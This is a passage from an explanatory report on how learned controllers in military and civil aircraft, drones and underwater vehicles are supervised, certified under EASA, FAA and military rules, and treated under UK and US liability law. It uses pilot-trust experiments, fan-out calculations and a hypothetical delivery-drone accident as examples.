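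Conference slides published in 2022 by NDIA, a US defence industry association, apply this idea to dogfights. They propose estimating the pilot's trust from signs such as heart rate, eye movements and taking over control, and comparing it with the software's record in similar situations. The cockpit could then prompt a pilot who trusts the software too much or too little. A learned controller has no such record in new situations, when the pilot most needs the prompt.

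Alerts also lose their value if most of them are false. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an alarm detects nearly all such faults but also sounds falsely once every 10 hours. There will be about 100 false alarms for each real one, so a pilot who ignored them all would be right about 99% of the time.

Training seems to help if it includes surprise. In a 2018 simulator experiment, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems. One group practised varied problems without knowing what would come next, while the other practised in a predictable way. The first group then did better when an unfamiliar problem surprised both groups. The test came soon after the training, but supervisors in service may wait years for a real failure.

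Supporters of automatic backups argue that a person should not be the main protection against fast hazards. The ground collision system on F-16s supports this view, since it has saved unconscious pilots. In another simulator study, an automated pilot that avoided enemy ships itself suffered less damage than one that waited for a person to intervene, although its missions took longer. The argument is strong for hazards with a measurable limit, such as the ground, but weaker for a landing on the wrong runway or an attack on the wrong target, where a person may notice something that no monitor measures.

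### Measuring pilots' trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put dogfighting software into the X-62A, also studied whether pilots would let such software fly while they managed a wider battle. DARPA reports that test pilots made many flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses.

According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, a safety pilot in the front seat of the L-29 carried out an AI's commands so that the software appeared to the evaluation pilot in the back to be flying the jet. This allowed researchers to study trust before the software was ready to control a jet, but it provided no evidence that the software could do so safely.

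The programme's main measure was time per disengagement, the average time before the pilot took over from the software. Researchers also tracked pilots' head and eye movements to compare how long the pilots spent checking the manoeuvres and how long they spent on battle management.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) tested objective, real-time measures of trust in autonomy with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots managed a mission while monitoring the software in a dogfight. The researchers recorded takeovers, how often the pilots checked the software, and mental workload, then compared these with traditional trust questionnaires.

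Highland and colleagues concluded that the measures could indicate trust in real time, but left it to future work to classify that trust as appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who looks up for 5 seconds in every minute may be using a reliable system efficiently or neglecting an unreliable one. To tell which, researchers also need to know how often the software makes dangerous mistakes. Time per disengagement has the same weakness, because it gets longer when the software improves and also when the pilot stops paying attention.

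*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment in which pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres while software appeared to control the aircraft. With an aid that helped them divide their attention, the pilots performed the tasks better, trusted the software more and had a lower workload. However, higher trust makes a pilot safer only if the software is reliable.

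Dan Javorsek, the programme's first manager, argued in *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (2022) that trust also requires far more flying. He compared the Air Force's one or two test aircraft with self-driving cars, which had covered millions of miles with people on the loop. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. That figure follows from the rule of three. Human drivers average about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the car would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

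He proposed converting squadrons of crewed aircraft to collect thousands of hours. The Air Force has since fitted F-16s with conversion kits, which is a step in that direction. DARPA (2026) says that Highland, who led the trust experiment, is taking over the programme that uses these jets.

### Four uncrewed aircraft in a simulator

A pilot who directs several aircraft has to judge each of them separately. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether one unreliable aircraft would make pilots distrust the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, the pilot watched four uncrewed aircraft, reported odd behaviour and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable aircraft.

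The unreliable aircraft did not significantly reduce trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase workload. The trust result is encouraging, but with only 13 pilots, a moderate loss of trust could easily go undetected, and Lyons said the result needed repeating. The simulated aircraft also made their errors within short scenarios, while the pilots were looking for them, which is an easier test of attention than an error after hundreds of uneventful hours.

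The War Zone describes a flight test in which a battle manager in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which then fought two mock enemies together. The battle manager did not also have to fly a fighter. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics executive admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. A February 2026 test replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22.

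### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a simple way to estimate how many vehicles one person can manage, which they call fan-out:

F = N/I + 1

N is neglect time, how long a vehicle works acceptably without attention, and I is interaction time, how long the person spends on it each time. If a vehicle works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, F = 10/2 + 1 = 6. While the person deals with one vehicle, the other five keep working.

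The answer of six assumes that the vehicles need help exactly in turn. In practice, two may need it at once while the person has nothing to do a few minutes later. The table shows what happens if both times vary randomly around the same averages, the person serves vehicles in the order they ask, and a vehicle stops working until the person has dealt with it. (It uses a standard queueing formula with exponentially distributed times.)

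| Vehicles | Share of time the person is busy | Vehicles working, on average | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 1.6 | 0.3 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 2.8 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 5.2 minutes |

With six vehicles, each request waits nearly 3 minutes on average, and only four vehicles are working at any moment instead of five.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. The table is consistent with this, because going from six vehicles to eight still gets some more work done. When robots are surveying an area, a longer wait may only delay the survey, and a better rule for choosing which robot to help next can recover some of the lost time. But a jet that needs permission to leave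 a missile's range may be shot down while it waits.

Interaction time also tends to grow with fleet size, because the person has to remember more about each vehicle. If recalling a vehicle's situation takes an extra minute, I rises to 3 minutes and F falls to 4.3. If one instruction in four is also wrong and the person has to start again, the average I rises to 4 minutes and F falls to 3.5.

How many vehicles a person can manage also depends on how accurately that person judges the vehicles' abilities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. It finds that the two most common fan-out models, which combine these times, overestimate how many robots people manage. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the actual number falls further below it as the person's estimate gets worse. In the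 example, a pilot who checks every 5 minutes on vehicles that could work alone for 10 manages only 5/2 + 1 = 3.5 vehicles. A pilot who waits 15 minutes leaves each vehicle waiting 5 minutes for help.

Emergencies with a common cause most reduce the number of vehicles one person can supervise. Suppose jamming affects all six vehicles in a fleet at once, and each needs 2 minutes of attention that must start within 3 minutes. The person can help the first immediately and the second after 2 minutes, but the third would have to wait 4. Four of the six get no help in time, although the same person could manage the fleet on a quiet day. An automatic fallback on each vehicle would help more here than a better display.

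### The F-22 and the YFQ-44A

In October 2026, the US Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reports that the pilot gave high-level orders and software on the uncrewed jet turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose whether any part of that software was trained.

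The test showed that the radio link, the cockpit controls and the uncrewed jet's software could work together in the air. The Air Force released no measurements of the pilot's workload, how long each order took, how often the pilot had to correct the aircraft, or how quickly the pilot noticed a mistake. Without interaction and neglect times, nobody can calculate a fan-out from the announcement.

The test also involved only one uncrewed aircraft, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, so the pilot never had to choose between two that needed help. The Air Force wants a fleet of 1,000, and New Atlas describes a plan to pair that many with 500 crewed fighters, or two for each. One person could manage two, going by the figures in the table, but those figures are for someone with nothing else to do. An F-22 pilot also has to fly a fighter, which may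 need attention every few seconds in combat.

A more informative test would have pilots direct one, two and four aircraft while flying their own, and would include some failures staged without warning. Researchers could then count the failures each pilot missed and time the responses to the rest. They could run most trials in a simulator and use a smaller number of flights to check whether pilots behave the same way in the air.

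## How regulators judge the evidence

Proofs, simulator runs, flight hours and pilot experiments each provide evidence about part of a vehicle's safety. To get approval, a manufacturer has to link this evidence to a list of hazards and convince a regulator that it covers every important one. In Europe, EASA is writing a detailed process for all learned components, while in the United States the FAA is working out methods for individual projects, starting with low-risk ones.

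### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. They work down the left side from the needs of the whole aircraft to the details of each part, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. The behaviour of a learned part comes from data and training, and the V has no step for checking either. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning equipment for aircraft, therefore added a second V at the bottom, making a W. EASA calls the added checks learning assurance.

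*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean that produced the process. The first ended in March 2020 and studied a network that guides a landing from camera images. The second ended in May 2021 and studied a network that detects other aircraft, focusing mainly on running a network on an aircraft's computer and explaining its outputs. Daedalean had a commercial interest in a workable route to approval, although EASA staff co-wrote the report, which explicitly does not promise certification. Both networks do perception, so neither project tried the process on a learned controller.

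| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | States what the learned part must do, how well, and in what conditions |
| Data management | Collects, labels, cleans and divides the data |
| Learning process management | Chooses the candidate networks, the training method and the measures of success |
| Training | Trains the candidates and picks the best |
| Learning process verification | Tests the chosen network on data that played no part in training |
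| Implementation | Converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Repeats the tests on the converted network and checks its speed and memory use |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the team used suitable data, and used them correctly, at every stage |
| Requirements verification | Tests the complete system against the original requirements |

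Developers choose the measures of success before training, which makes it harder to pick whichever measure flatters the finished network.

### Data requirements

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) divides these stages into objectives. The developer starts by listing the parameters of the operating domain and a range for each. Some parameters come from the aircraft's task, such as height and visibility, and others come from the equipment, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera. The developer also sets requirements for the data, including their accuracy, origin, labelling and protection against corruption.

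The data must be complete, meaning they cover the whole operating domain. One check divides each parameter's range into intervals and counts the examples in every combination. A runway detector with five parameters of ten intervals each would have 100,000 combinations, so a set of 60,000 images would leave at least 40,000 empty. A sixth such parameter would multiply the combinations by ten. EASA accepts that judging completeness usually takes experts and several methods, and that nobody can list every background that might appear in an image.

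The data must also be representative, meaning that conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. Developers who apply this too literally can make a system less safe. If heavy fog occurs on one landing in 500, a representative set of 60,000 images contains only about 120 in fog, which may be too few for training or testing.

The developer then divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set for the final check. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any example with the other two. That rule still allows near-duplicates, such as two pictures taken a second apart on the same landing. The BlueROV2 readings had the same problem. EASA also warns that if engineers retrain the network because of poor test results, the test set may no longer be valid, because they have in effect started to use it for training. They may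 then have to collect a new one.

Some developers will use AI tools for part of this work, such as labelling images. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that such a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise, the developer has to qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

### How well test results carry over to service

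A network can do well on its training data and badly in service. EASA asks developers to put a number on the possible difference, called a generalisation bound. One formula in its guidance is

G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

G is the gap between the error rates in training and in service, and N is the number of training examples. The quantity d measures how flexible this type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong.

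For a classifier about as large as the steering network with 5,252 adjustable numbers, d is probably more than 5,000. If d is 5,000 and δ is 5%, the gap G is 0.17 with a million training examples. The formula therefore can't rule out an error rate as high as 18% in service for a network that got 1% of its training examples wrong. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 620 million examples.

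EASA concedes that these bounds are often useless for large networks and allows developers to use a large separate test set instead. By a standard statistical bound, about 15,000 independent test examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. This is practical, but a margin of one percentage point is too coarse to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 approaches, let alone one in a billion hours.

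Developers also have to test whether small changes matter. They retrain with some examples replaced or from another random starting point, to see whether training gives consistent results. They test the finished network on inputs with added sensor noise, conditions at the edges of the operating domain, inputs from outside it, and inputs chosen to cause mistakes. EASA considers formal proof promising for this last group but says current methods cover only small regions around particular inputs. The ACAS Xu proofs covered wider ranges, but those networks have only five input variables.

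### The deployed network

Training usually takes place on large computers, but the aircraft carries a smaller one. Engineers therefore freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training and often store each weight less precisely. If weights between −1 and 1 are stored in steps of 1/127, a weight of 0.347 is rounded to 44/127, or about 0.3465. One such change is harmless, but thousands together can alter a command.

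The developer must identify every conversion and assess its effect. Tests on the aircraft's own hardware then measure the longest time the converted network can take to respond and check that its outputs match the original's within a tolerance set in advance. A late command can be as dangerous as a wrong one, as the submarine with delayed depth readings showed.

After approval, the operator has to record data from service so that the developer can detect gradual changes in conditions, such as a replacement camera with different colours. The controller is not allowed to adapt to those changes itself, because EASA will not accept online learning at this stage. This excludes adaptive networks like the one NASA flew on the F-15. EASA also restricts unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, to parts at design assurance level D.

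### From guidance to law in Europe

The 2024 guidance is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a single aircraft through a certification review item, a document that settles how a project will handle an issue the rules do not cover well. In November 2025, the agency took the first step towards general rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA describes it as a response to the European Union's AI Act.

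Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends several articles of the EU's main aviation law, covering airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components. These duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not impose them directly on aircraft makers, and the wording "take into account" leaves room to adapt them to aviation. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

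NPA 2025-07 sets out general specifications but does not yet build them into the rules for each type of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", and that a second proposal would build the specifications into those rules in 2026. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from drones to pilot licences.

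EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* lists no second AI proposal up to its entry for 28 April 2026, and the agency's September conference paper mentions only the first. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027. Until EASA and the Commission adopt the proposed texts, a developer can use them to predict what the agency will ask for, but can't claim legal compliance by following them.

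Guidance on reinforcement learning is further behind. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It is the first EASA guidance to cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the learned controllers in jets and underwater vehicles. It also adds AI based on written logic and Level 3 operations, in which the person may be remote or absent. The document is still a draft, and the final version would not be binding.

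### The FAA and overarching properties

The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with uses in which a failure would do little harm, learning from them, and then writing guidance for more dangerous ones. The agency intends to keep existing standards where they work. This gradual approach avoids writing detailed rules before anyone has experience to base them on, but it gives an applicant with a level A design less idea of what the FAA will accept.

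One candidate for such designs is a set of three "overarching properties", which Michael Holloway of NASA described in 2019:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

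Suppose a navy wants a submarine that holds its depth quietly, but the requirements mention only depth. A network that constantly moves the hydroplanes could meet those requirements and still be too noisy, which is a failure of intent. If the network holds its depth in still water but not in an expected current, it lacks correctness. If it has also learned to dive when the speed sensor freezes, it lacks innocuity.

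The FAA and NASA are considering the properties as an alternative to existing standards, for software those standards do not suit. A developer argues that the software has each property and supports every premise of the argument with evidence. Unlike DO-178C, the method does not require anyone to trace individual weights.

### One hazard in a runway-alignment system

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre of the runway after touchdown. The researchers wrote the report at GE for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. Three cameras each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. A conventional flight management computer combines the estimates, and an autopilot steers.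 The learned part does perception, but the researchers still assume level A because steering off the runway could be catastrophic.

One hazard runs through their analysis like this:

1. The hazard is that the system steers the aircraft the wrong way while landing.
2. This could happen if the cameras and networks together supply a misleading distance or angle.
3. A network could do so if an image is slightly noisy, tilted or stretched in a way that its training did not include.
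4. The researchers therefore require the training data to include all known variations, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
5. A premise of the innocuity argument is that such requirements deal with every failure the safety assessment identified. They may apply to the network or to the equipment that receives its output.
6. The developer has to supply evidence that the premise is true. The method does not prescribe what kind.

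For a tilted camera, an engineer's evidence might include the largest tilt the mounting allows, the tilted images in the training set, and the network's errors on a separate set of tilted images. The researchers did not produce such evidence, because they were testing the structure of the argument.

A network can give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has not seen before, and nothing inside the network would reveal the mistake. As another safeguard, the flight management computer must announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

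### Gaps in the runway argument

The requirement in step 4 concerns the contents of the training data, so a developer could satisfy it completely and still have an inaccurate network. Under the other requirements, the network must compute the angle of the nose, but they set no error limit and omit the distance from the centre line. Paul and colleagues call the training requirement notional and treat its quality as outside their scope.

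The example network shows why a limit matters. Other researchers had trained it on 179,327 simulated images of a single runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. The score combines squared errors in distance and angle, so it does not measure how far from the centre line the aircraft might roll.

Shared weaknesses also make the disagreement check less reliable. Suppose each network gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 landings. If the three failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion landings. But networks trained on the same images will probably share weaknesses. If only 1% of one network's failures came from a cause that affected all three, such as worn runway markings, they would fail together about once in 100,000 landings. They might then give the same wrong answer, which the check would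 not detect.

The report does not give the length of a cycle, but the training images were one second apart. If a cycle also took one second, an aircraft rolling along the centreline at 50 metres a second with its nose 2 degrees off would move about 17 metres sideways in ten cycles, most of the way to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. A real system would work faster. Even then, announcing a failure helps little if nobody can take over, and one version of the design has no human supervisor.

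Each network also has a filter that rejects unusual images. When the filter rejects an image, the network gives no estimate instead of a possibly wrong one, but the hazard analysis rates the loss of all three estimates during landing as catastrophic too. The filter therefore cannot reject every doubtful image.

The researchers acknowledge the largest gaps. Their innocuity argument depends on a complete list of possible failures, and they say it is hard to prove that a list is complete. They also leave open how to calculate a network's failure probability, how to define an unusual image, how to test efficiently whether data are representative, and how to detect failures in operation. Without a failure probability, nobody can compare the system with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The work clearly shows where a level A argument needs evidence, but not that anyone can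 obtain it.

### The industry standard and assurance cases

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a development standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Committee members planned to limit the first issue to supervised learning with frozen weights, which would exclude controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would use the standard to fill in details, such as how to define an operating domain. The agency's September 2026 summary of its AI work does not mention the standard, and Paul and colleagues rely on older ones.

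Developers of such controllers can instead build an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York created a method called AMLAS for machine learning in general. It covers safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment in turn, and produces part of the argument at each stage. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as an iterative process called AMLAS-RL. The worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything.

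The applicant has to show that the simulator is realistic and that a high score goes with safe behaviour, rather than defend a set of labelled examples. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop when the right action is unclear, as a wheeled vehicle can, so the applicant would also have to show that a backup can keep it flying.

An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which had no learned parts, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a long service record meant the aircraft was safe. They had also left open more than 40% of the hazards they identified. A reviewer of a learned controller could make a similar mistake if millions of simulated flights made them equally confident.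 Some researchers therefore list specific reasons to doubt each premise of an assurance case and try to answer them.

### Learned functions already in service

No aviation authority appears to have announced approval of a learned inner loop for a passenger aircraft. The uses closest to approval, such as the Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes, are low-risk and leave the steering to a pilot or conventional software. Even for that network, the FAA has only agreed to a method, which is a step before approving a product.

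Loon's balloons flew in regular service with a learned outer loop, but they are a poor precedent for judging learned controllers. International rules for uncrewed free balloons mainly control where they fly, how visible they are and how operators end a flight, and do not require a certificate for the navigation software. The authorities could let the balloons fly without judging the network because a light balloon drifting high above other traffic endangered few people. Similar operating limits could allow other learned controllers into service early, for example on survey drones that stay over empty land.

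### Military airworthiness

The American armed services approve their own aircraft, which do not need an FAA certificate. They use the airworthiness criteria in their handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and adapt them to each aircraft. They also use a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which classifies software by how much control it has and how much harm it could do.

The highest class covers software that controls dangerous hardware by itself when nobody could step in to prevent an accident. If that accident could kill someone, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. A network that moved the elevator of an uncrewed jet could fall into this class, but analysing its code would reveal little about its weights.

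However, the military can accept risks that a civil regulator normally can't. If the developer cannot complete the required analysis, the programme records the software's contribution to risk as high, and a senior official decides whether to accept it. This gives the services a legal way to fly aircraft such as the X-62A and collaborative combat aircraft without the evidence that civil level A approval would require. Accepting the risk can be reasonable for a test over an empty range with a safety pilot aboard, but it is harder to justify over a town, because the people below have not agreed to it.

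### Submarines and underwater vehicles

No marine equivalent of an airliner's certificate applies to every type of vessel. The state where a ship is registered, called the flag state, sets its safety requirements and often relies on a classification society to inspect it. Societies such as DNV, Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping have rules for crewed submersibles that cover pressure hulls, life support, batteries and emergency ascent. These rules grew out of the main causes of death in submersibles, and they contain little to help an inspector judge a trained network.

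Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. It sets goals for matters such as structure, stability and control, and lets the designer show how the vehicle meets them. A learned controller could fit into such a scheme, but the designer and the inspector would have to agree on the evidence themselves.

Many vehicles are never classified. Operators usually treat a small survey vehicle as part of the equipment of the ship that launches it. Navies approve their own submarines, sometimes with a classification society's help. Even a crewed craft can escape inspection if nobody enforces the rules. The *Titan* submersible, which imploded in 2023 with five people aboard, had no flag registration or classification. Its control system did not cause the implosion, but the case shows that rules for learned steering would also need to be enforced.

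The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships applies only to surface ships, so it does not cover submersibles, whether a person or a network steers them. It applies mostly to cargo ships covered by the main international safety convention, which excludes warships and most cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage. The organisation planned a voluntary version of the code for May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032. Its separate guidelines for passenger submersibles date from 2001 and are written for craft with a pilot aboard.

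### New rules or existing ones

Supporters of existing rules point out that a requirement such as "no single failure may be catastrophic" applies to any technology. With run-time assurance, the authority can also approve the monitor and backup under familiar standards. If rules written specially for AI define it too broadly, they could add paperwork for software that engineers already know how to check. EASA's 2024 definition of AI includes expert rules and statistical methods as well as machine learning, although its guidance so far covers only machine learning.

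The case for new rules starts from the same system-level requirements, which specify how safe an aircraft must be but not how many images to collect, how to keep a test set independent or what to do when retraining changes the weights. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* supports this view. Developers also seem to find the present situation difficult. EASA reports that its high safety standards are pushing some applicants away from machine learning and back towards AI based on written knowledge.

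The two positions are closer than they sound, because the FAA also finds its guidance for learned AI inadequate but expects its basic requirements to hold. Existing law is probably sufficient where a trusted monitor can detect every dangerous command in time, but new rules for evidence are needed where no monitor can, such as when a network identifies the runway. For a level A network of that kind, new rules will not be enough, because nobody has yet shown how to produce the evidence they would have to require.

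## Liability for damage

A regulator's approval allows a vehicle to operate but rarely settles who pays if it later injures someone. Courts decide that, mostly under rules much older than learned controllers. Under fault liability, usually called negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Strict liability requires proof only that the vehicle caused the injury, however careful the defendant was. Under product liability, which applies mainly to makers, the injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

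Reasonable care depends partly on what a precaution costs. The American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. English courts weigh the same factors without the formula. Suppose extra tests of a drone's new software cost £50,000 and would cut each drone's chance of injuring someone in a year from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If an average injury costs £200,000, the tests save £40 a year for each drone. A company with one drone could reasonably skip them. For a company with 5,000 drones running the same weights, they would save £200,000 a year, and skipping them would be careless.

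### A delivery drone after an update

In this hypothetical case, a delivery company in England hires a 12-kilogram drone for a year from a leasing firm. A frozen network in the outer loop chooses the path down to a customer's garden, and a conventional inner loop keeps the drone level. In March the software supplier retrains the network to make deliveries faster, the drone's maker approves the new weights, and the drone downloads them. A week later it cuts across a pavement on its way down and hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost £200,000. A remote pilot is watching six drones at the time and can stop any of them.

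| Defendant | Type of claim | What the pedestrian must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery company | Strict liability for ground damage | The drone injured her while it was flying |
| Remote pilot | Negligence | A careful pilot would have stopped the drone in time |
| Maker | Product liability or negligence | The drone was defective, or the maker approved the update carelessly, and this caused the injury |
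| Software supplier | Negligence, and perhaps product liability | The supplier trained or tested the update carelessly, and this caused the injury |

The first claim is so much easier than the others that she would have little reason to bring them.

### Strict liability for ground damage

In the UK, Section 76 of the *Civil Aviation Act 1982* makes an aircraft's owner pay for injury or damage the aircraft causes on land or water, even without proof of negligence. If someone hires the aircraft for more than 14 days and the owner employs none of the crew, the hirer is liable instead. The delivery company is therefore liable in this case, but the leasing firm would be if the drone had been hired for only ten days.

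This rule fits uncrewed aircraft awkwardly. The Law Commission (2024), which reviews the law of England and Wales, noted that when a drone has no crew, any hire of more than 14 days makes the hirer liable, even if the owner still runs the flights. It proposed moving liability to the hirer only if the contract also makes the hirer responsible for operating the drone. A victim's own carelessness can weaken a claim, but English courts have not decided whether it defeats the claim or only reduces the damages.

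Victims of ordinary crashes have already been able to claim under section 76 without having to explain what caused the crash. In December 1999 a Korean Air cargo jet crashed near Stansted Airport after the captain's attitude display failed. People who lived nearby sued under the section, and in 2003 the High Court held that such claims could cover psychiatric illness as well as physical injury.

In the United States, New Jersey and Delaware make aircraft owners liable by statute for ground damage without fault, but most states require proof of negligence. In those states, the pedestrian would need to find out why the drone crossed the pavement, or persuade the court to infer negligence from the accident itself. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), a California court allowed this inference for a passenger who was hurt while an airliner was on autopilot. The airline could rebut it by showing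 that the autopilot had not caused the accident, or that the cause could not have been prevented.

English law has the same doctrine. The Law Commission cites a case in which judges inferred negligence from the crash of a small aircraft because its operator offered no explanation. The Commission thinks a court could draw a similar inference against a maker, although the facts would be more complicated. Replying that nobody can explain the network's decision would probably not be enough, because the court wants an explanation consistent with proper care.

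### Compulsory insurance

British law requires insurance for nearly every flight, because a defendant with no money cannot pay compensation. The main exception is for uncrewed aircraft under 20 kilograms flown only for sport or recreation. The delivery drone is lighter than that, but it needs insurance because its flights are commercial.

The law sets minimum cover in special drawing rights (SDRs), an International Monetary Fund unit worth a little over £1. The minimum for injury and damage to third parties depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off mass. It is 750,000 SDRs in the lowest band, which runs up to 500 kilograms, so the 12-kilogram drone needs as much cover as a 400-kilogram aircraft.

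Mass is a poor guide to the risk from learned controllers. If a bad update reaches 1,000 drones overnight, they can all make the same mistake the next morning, and their insurer may face many claims in one week. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends that the government's review of drone insurance consider the risk of the operation, flights in which one pilot controls several aircraft, access to accident data, and war risk.

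### Remote pilots and an early autopilot case

Courts dealt with pilots who relied on automation long before aircraft used neural networks. In July 1947, a US Army "Black Widow" fighter flying on a conventional autopilot at 220 miles an hour hit a light aircraft over Ohio, killing both people aboard the light aircraft. The fighter pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and had never seen the other aircraft. The fighter would have travelled nearly a mile in each interval.

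In *Brouse v. United States*, Freed (1949) held the government liable. The judge found that those in charge of an aircraft under "robot control" still had a duty to keep a constant lookout, and that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. He awarded just under $20,000 in total for the two deaths and the aircraft.

The same reasoning applies to a pilot supervising a network, but it helps a victim only if careful supervision could have prevented the harm. If the drone turned towards the pavement two seconds before it hit the pedestrian, a careful remote pilot could not have stopped it, and the claim against the pilot would fail. The claim might succeed if the drone had flown oddly for a minute or the pilot had ignored an alert. The company would normally have to pay for its employee's carelessness, and it could also be negligent itself for asking one person to watch six drones.

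The Law Commission wants to keep the current legal definition of a remote pilot, which covers anyone who oversees an automatic flight and can intervene. Someone who supervises a fleet and overrides it only in emergencies would still be a remote pilot. A flight is legally autonomous only if no pilot can intervene. For autonomous flights, the Commission recommends moving some of the pilot's responsibilities to the operator.

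### Product liability and downloaded weights

Claims against the maker and the software supplier are harder. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it predates software downloads. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of a product as "any goods or electricity", where goods include aircraft. The drone is clearly a product, but downloaded weights may not be, so their supplier may be liable only for negligence.

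The maker has a different defence under the 1987 Act, which is that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If it delivered the drone in January and the March update introduced the fault, the pedestrian may again have to prove negligence.

She would also have to show that the new version is defective. Investigators could replay the drone's logs and find that, with the old weights, it would have waited for her to pass. That would be strong evidence that the update caused the accident. But if the old version injured four people per million deliveries and the new one injures two, the maker would argue that the update made the drone safer. She would argue that people are entitled to expect a drone not to fly into a pavement with people on it, whatever its average record.

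The legal test is how much safety people are generally entitled to expect, and a better average safety record does not settle whether a drone meets it. A claimant's best evidence might be that the maker left out a simple monitor that could have blocked descents over people. She could then argue that the whole drone was defective without explaining how its network works.

The maker may also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This suits a drug with an unknown side effect better than a network that fails in a situation engineers could have simulated. A maker that didn't run the simulation would have trouble using this defence.

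### The EU's new product liability rules

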